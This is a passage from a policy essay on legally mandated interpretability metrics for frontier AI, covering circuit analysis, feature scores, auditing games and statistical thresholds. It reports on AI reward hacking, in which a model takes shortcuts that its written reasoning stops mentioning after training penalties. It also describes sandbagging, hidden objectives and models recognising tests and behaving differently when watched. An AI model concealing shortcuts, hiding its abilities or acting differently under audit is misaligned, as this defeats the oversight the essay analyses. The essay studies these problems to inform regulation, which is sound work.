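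A legal duty now has fewer prominent supporters. Sengupta and colleagues come fairly close to supporting one, since they want buyers to demand traceable models in their contracts. The strongest practical argument for a duty is that the alternatives are getting worse. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and recognise tests more often, regulators will learn less each year from written reasoning and behavioural tests. Henry adds that a model can defeat a test by behaving differently when watched, but that this doesn't obviously defeat a tool that reads what the model is computing.

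Voluntary publication also puts the more open companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic drew criticism for an incomplete account of test awareness because it had published a figure. A competitor that never measured test awareness would have given critics nothing to quote. Amodei's disclosure rule would partly fix this if it made the competitor state publicly that it hadn't measured it.

Supporters of a duty can also point to the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of "interpretability" or "activation", and OpenAI's 51-page report had none. This doesn't show that interpretability tools would have prevented the breach. By OpenAI's account, the existing monitor would have raised the alarm in time if it had been switched on, and Henry accepts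 that the tools for analysing such an episode are still at an early stage.

But the investigators couldn't try them, because they couldn't run the main model involved, an experimental one. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run it either. Lawmakers could address this by requiring developers to preserve any model involved in a serious incident and to let investigators run it with access to its activations. They wouldn't have to choose an interpretability method or set a threshold to do so.

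## Whether a numerical interpretability requirement would hold for frontier AI

Unlike a duty to preserve a model after an incident, a duty to show that a developer understands its model would probably need a number, because otherwise the company could file a few attractive findings and say it had complied. Researchers already calculate several figures that a legislator could write into such a rule. A figure is worth requiring only if it is reproducible, meaning that two competent teams get roughly the same result from the same model, and valid, meaning that a better figure reflects better understanding.

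### How much of a behaviour a circuit explains

A developer that has traced a circuit can switch off everything else in the network and see how much of the behaviour survives:

share explained = (score with only the circuit − score with everything off) ÷ (score of the whole model − score with everything off)

Suppose a model has to finish the sentence "Anna and Tom found the keys, and Tom handed them to". The whole model scores "Anna" 4 points higher than "Tom", the circuit alone scores it 3.4 points higher, and a network with everything off scores the two names equally. The circuit then explains 85% of the behaviour. Switching off a connection means replacing its value with another, as in the deletion tests for ordinary explanations. If a different replacement changes the gap to 2.2 points for the circuit and 1 point for the network with everything off, the share falls to (2.2 − 1) ÷ (4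 − 1), or 40%.

The analyst also has to make choices when finding the circuit. Mahale measured how much these choices matter for GPT-2 small and this kind of sentence, using only options that other researchers had published. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs of analyses that still disagree when all analyses make the same choice on that row.

| Choice | Options | Disagreement left |
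|---|---|---|
| How to measure performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces a connection that is switched off | 7 | 70.1% |
| How to rank the connections | 7 | 70.2% |
| Where to set the cut-off for the circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| Which altered sentences supply the replacement values | 4 | 70.9% |
| How to word the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 | 73.1% |

One of the seven ranking methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. More than half of these produced no circuit that met the cut-off, so the results come from 7,561 analyses.

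The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections, as two circuits of 200 connections each would if they had 15 in common (15 ÷ 385). Once Mahale had converted the circuits into statements for filing, two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. In the most common statement, from 41.1% of analyses, the behaviour was in the early layers and spread over many components. In the next most common, from 28.5%, it was in the late layers and in few components. If a developer filed one and an auditor filed the other, the regulator would have two contradictory accounts of the same small model.

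None of the controls brought disagreement within the 20% limit that Mahale had set before running the analysis. Of the controls in the table, holding the performance measure constant helped most, but analysts still disagreed more than half the time. Dropping the number of components from the statement reduced disagreement to 57.3%, and also comparing only circuits of the same size reduced it to 27.1%. A version written for people affected by a decision, with only two possible statements, still differed in 39.5% of pairs.

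The circuits Mahale compared weren't interchangeable, so it matters which one an analyst finds. If the network had contained several circuits that did the same job, they should have tended to complete the same sentences correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, but that is almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right.

The circuits weren't arbitrary, since their average overlap was about 45 times what chance would give for circuits of 200 connections. Among circuits of equal size, the statements disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Mahale tested only one task, and doesn't know whether the far greater number of components in a frontier model would make agreement better or worse.

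A regulator could get agreement by specifying all seven choices. American credit regulators did something similar when they approved two formulas for picking reasons. But those formulas start from points that the scorecard actually adds up, so specifying the comparison group determines the answer. With circuits, nobody knows which settings are right, and if a rule specified the wrong ones, every developer would report the same wrong result.

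Agreement is also easy to get from circuits that are too big to be useful. In Mahale's data, all the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, and so did random circuits of those sizes, because a circuit that large involves nearly every component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in this analysis. A developer facing a rule that 80% of analyses must agree, or that a circuit must explain 90% of a behaviour, could pass by reporting about a third of the network's connections. The rule would also need a size limit and a justification for that limit.

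### How well features can be described

A developer could report instead how well its descriptions of features predict when those features are active. The usual test has two steps. A language model reads some passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a description, such as "mentions of court proceedings". Then it sees new passages and uses only the description to predict which of them activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as

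description score = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

With equal numbers of active and silent passages, guessing gives 0.5. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies the test to 100 single neurons, with 20 passages for each. An ordinary small network scored 0.565, barely better than guessing. A wider network designed so that few neurons are active at once scored 0.866. An ordinary network as wide as that one scored 0.667, so the extra neurons don't account for most of the gain. The test can therefore detect a difference in design.

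An automated interpretability score can also be high for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the learned weights of several language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that received noise in place of text scored close to chance.

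The likely reason is that even a random network passes on the structure of the text it is given. For example, it can have a feature that is active only at the word "Tuesday", which is easy to describe even though the network represents nothing about calendars. Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained networks tended to respond to a wider range of words, while those in random networks stayed tied to one or a few. The description score does not capture this difference. The smallest networks did show a clear gap between trained and random versions, but it narrowed as the networks grew, which is discouraging for using the score on frontier models.

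In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied a weakened sparse autoencoder to a trained model. They held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values, so that it could learn much less about the model. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version, so both would have passed a legal threshold of 0.85.

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features to check which ones the tools recovered. In the more realistic version of the test, three of four standard designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43%. The tools mostly found the features that were active most often, whereas a developer looking for a rare and dangerous tendency needs to find features that are seldom active.

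Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every score with a random baseline. A rule could require developers to report the difference. In the second experiment, the reported figure would then have been 0.03 instead of 0.90. The difference is a much better number to publish, but it is still an average over a sample. If a developer tests 100 of the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, each feature has a 1 in 300,000 chance of being tested.

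### What a model admits in its written reasoning

A rule could also ask how often a model's written reasoning mentions something that testers can check in another way. Shortcuts are a convenient example. A model with a programming exercise might write code that produces the answers the test expects without solving the problem. If testers can recognise such solutions from the code, they can calculate

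silent share = shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention ÷ all shortcuts taken

In October 2026 Google published results from an accidental experiment on this figure. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that wasn't part of any product. Over the run, words to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, and the silent share rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

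Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A count of suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and leaving four times as many unmentioned. These counts are only a rough guide because the 26% is an indirect measure.

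The mechanism is simple. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training process adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Say a solution that passes the test earns 1 point and reasoning that mentions a shortcut loses half a point. On a hard problem that the model can solve honestly one time in five, the average scores are:

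| Attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 |

Training pushes the model towards the last row. The penalty was meant to make shortcuts rarer, but the grader could apply it only to what the model wrote, and the model could avoid it more easily by writing less than by taking fewer shortcuts.

Reporting the silent share has no such effect, because the figure isn't used in training. A developer that measures 36.4% after training and publishes it gives the regulator accurate information, but if it then uses the figure as a training signal, it changes how the model's reasoning relates to its behaviour, and the next measurement may be worthless. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

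A legal pass mark would make that distinction harder to maintain. If a model could not go on sale with a silent share above 10%, the developer would have a strong reason to train for a lower one. Choosing the best-scoring of 20 finished versions would also favour models that happen to look good on the test, though much more weakly than training does. A rule could forbid training on the measure, but Google already avoided doing so and still introduced its penalty by accident. Developers would at least need to report what their graders had access to during training, along with the silent share.

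### Finding a planted problem

A regulator could instead test whether auditors can find a known problem. One team trains a flaw into a copy of a model, and another team has to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, which used a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Results were worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where auditors looking for models that concealed their abilities classified one of five correctly and later two of five. These numbers are too small to support any statistical guarantee.

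This kind of test has a big advantage over the other measures because it measures only whether the auditor found the flaw, not which circuit they traced or how well they could describe a feature. London makes a similar case for validating medical AI instead of explaining it.

Human teams can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a bias against AI regulation and a secret preference for one country's interests. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

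That tool generated varied prompts and didn't look inside the model. Interpretability tools helped the agent with some models, but made no difference or worsened its results with others. In one set of models, the agent spotted the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools. A law that required interpretability tools by name might therefore make audits worse. However, the agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often had the right evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. A stronger auditor might get more out of the same tools.

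### How many trials are enough

A high success rate in a few trials can be luck. The usual precaution is to report a 95% lower bound, the lowest true success rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result. If auditors find nine of ten planted flaws, the bound is the rate *p* at which they would find nine or more only 5% of the time:

10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.05

The solution is about 0.61. Nine out of ten sounds like 90%, but it supports a claim of only 61%.

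To support a claim of 90%, the auditors need a result that someone with a true rate of 90% would match or beat less than 5% of the time. Such a person would find 28 out of 28 with probability 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, and 29 out of 29 with probability 4.7%. The auditors therefore need at least 29 trials if they miss none, and 46 if they miss one.

| Result | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 25% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
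| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 45 of 46 | 90% |

A pass mark of 29 out of 29 would also fail most good auditors. An auditor with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 flaws. If the test had 200 trials and allowed up to 12 misses, that auditor would pass about four times in five, and one with a true rate of 90% would still fail at least 95% of the time. But making 200 flawed copies of a frontier model would be very expensive.

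Repeating the test on the same model is cheaper than testing another one, but it provides less evidence. The agent in *AuditBench* made 896 attempts with each set of tools, but on only 56 models and 14 behaviours. If it can't recognise flattery, 16 more attempts to detect it won't reveal much. The test also has to include models with nothing planted in them. Otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by reporting a sufficiently vague flaw every time.

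### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

The weakest point of the method is the formula's assumption that the planted flaws are a fair sample of the flaws that matter. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to show one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They planted each quirk by several methods and adjusted the training so that it appeared about equally often whichever method they used. How easily interpretability tools found the quirk still depended heavily on the planting method. One tool identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

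The same auditor could therefore pass or fail depending on how the test was built. In *AuditBench*, average success likewise ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the models. Szablewski and colleagues advise test designers to plant each behaviour in many different ways and to report how strongly the model shows it. They also found that the tools generally worked best when they could compare the altered model with the clean original, which auditors of a real frontier model often don't have.

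Their models had only about a billion weights, and submarines are a very different subject from deception. Results for larger models could differ in either direction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours helps with ones that arise naturally.

The uncertainty affects what a clean audit is worth. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a certain kind of hidden flaw, and the auditors find nothing. If they would have found such a flaw 90% of the time, the remaining chance is

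(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

Finding nine of ten planted flaws can support a detection rate of 61%, which leaves a 4.2% chance of a flaw. If real flaws are harder to find than planted ones and the true detection rate is 30%, the chance is 7.2%, and the audit has changed very little. A regulator who would delay a release at a 5% chance but not at 1% needs to know which detection rate to believe.

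### A published figure or a pass mark

Evidence from the earlier sectors supports compulsory reporting more than thresholds. When device makers could choose what to publish, their summaries covered an average of 3.3 of 17 items, so voluntary reports on frontier AI would probably omit a good deal. The rule for hospital software made reporting compulsory but let vendors choose the performance measure, which made their figures hard to compare. A frontier rule could avoid both problems by specifying the measure, the settings and the random baseline, and by requiring developers to report the result whatever it is. It should also require the actual value, since Fujifilm's statement that its software had met a 70% criterion gave buyers very little information.

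A regulator can enforce a pass mark without arguing about what a figure means, and a developer knows when it has done enough. Public buyers could write one into a contract, as VDE's grades would allow. But Canada's 80% mitigation threshold shows how a cut-off can make the last few points matter more than all the others, and a frontier developer can also train the system on the measure, which a Canadian department can't do.

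Frontier AI has few developers, which makes the comparison with credit and medicine less reliable. A credit regulator could study thousands of lenders before deciding what a normal figure looks like. With only a handful of frontier developers, a pass mark would more or less decide whether particular companies could sell their models, and each would lobby accordingly. But the small number also makes detailed reports more practical, because a regulator could spend a month on each frontier model. Nobody at the FDA can do that for more than a thousand devices.

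In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write that interpretability research lacks agreed standards of success, and propose judging it by the decisions it makes possible. A report could follow that advice by stating what the developer did because of a finding, such as delaying a release or retraining the model, and whether a simpler method would have found the same thing. This information would be harder to score than a percentage, but a regulator reading a few reports a year doesn't need to score it.

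A threshold makes more sense for auditors than for models. A regulator could require an audit team to find a set share of planted flaws before its opinion counts, much as a laboratory must identify known samples before it tests unknown ones. Because the test is of the auditors, the developer would gain nothing from training its model to do well on a published measure.

### Who holds the test

Public-sector experience suggests that developers should not be left to assess their own work. In New York, even city officials found far fewer potential breaches of the hiring law than state auditors did among the same companies. In credit, the FinRegLab study is a more encouraging example because companies cooperated with outside testers. Keeping some details of a test secret would also help, as it can with disguised credit models.

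Keeping planted flaws secret is harder with frontier models. A regulator can test a credit model on its own computers, but it can't easily plant a flaw in a model whose weights belong to someone else. Orgad and colleagues point out that the most powerful models are often proprietary, which keeps outsiders from applying most interpretability methods to them. A workable compromise might be for the regulator to choose the flaws, a few of the developer's engineers to train them into the model under an obligation of secrecy, and a separate team to look for them. The evaluators that the draft SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could supervise this. A few people would still know the flaws, and with so few developers and audit teams, the same flaws couldn't be reused for long.

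A frontier model may also respond to being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but a frontier model can come to recognise tests without anybody intending it, as the evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 shows. If a model behaves differently in an audit, the regulator gets a misleading result even when the developer is honest. None of the earlier sectors had to deal with this, because a scorecard gives the same applicant the same points whether or not it is being audited. Regulator-held tests protect against a dishonest developer, but the regulator would also need the developer's internal evidence about test awareness.

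### Fixed or revisable methods

Credit offers the strongest argument for fixing a method. The commentary's two formulas date from the 1980s and still work on any scorecard, so lenders could build systems around them. Hospital software shows the problem with unstable requirements, since vendors had little reason to improve their model cards once ONC had proposed dropping them. Guidance can also be too easy to change, as the CFPB showed when it withdrew its circulars on algorithms.

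Frontier models change too quickly for a method to last as the credit formulas have. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence. If more of a model's reasoning happens out of sight, a limit on the silent share could become easier to meet but less informative, because the written part would cover less of what the model does.

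A statute could contain the lasting duties to test, publish the results and give auditors access, and a technical document could name the current measures and planted flaws. The regulator would revise that document on a fixed date each year so that developers could plan for changes. The European standards bodies have missed their deadlines, and the regulator might too, so the old version would have to stay in force until a new one was ready.

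Changing the measure also makes it harder to track results over time. Canada has altered its questionnaire so often that raw totals from different years can't be compared. Developers could avoid this by reporting results on both the old and new measures for one year after each change. Only a few frontier models are released each year, so the regulator would get few overlapping results, but enough to notice if a model that did well on the old measure did badly on the new one.
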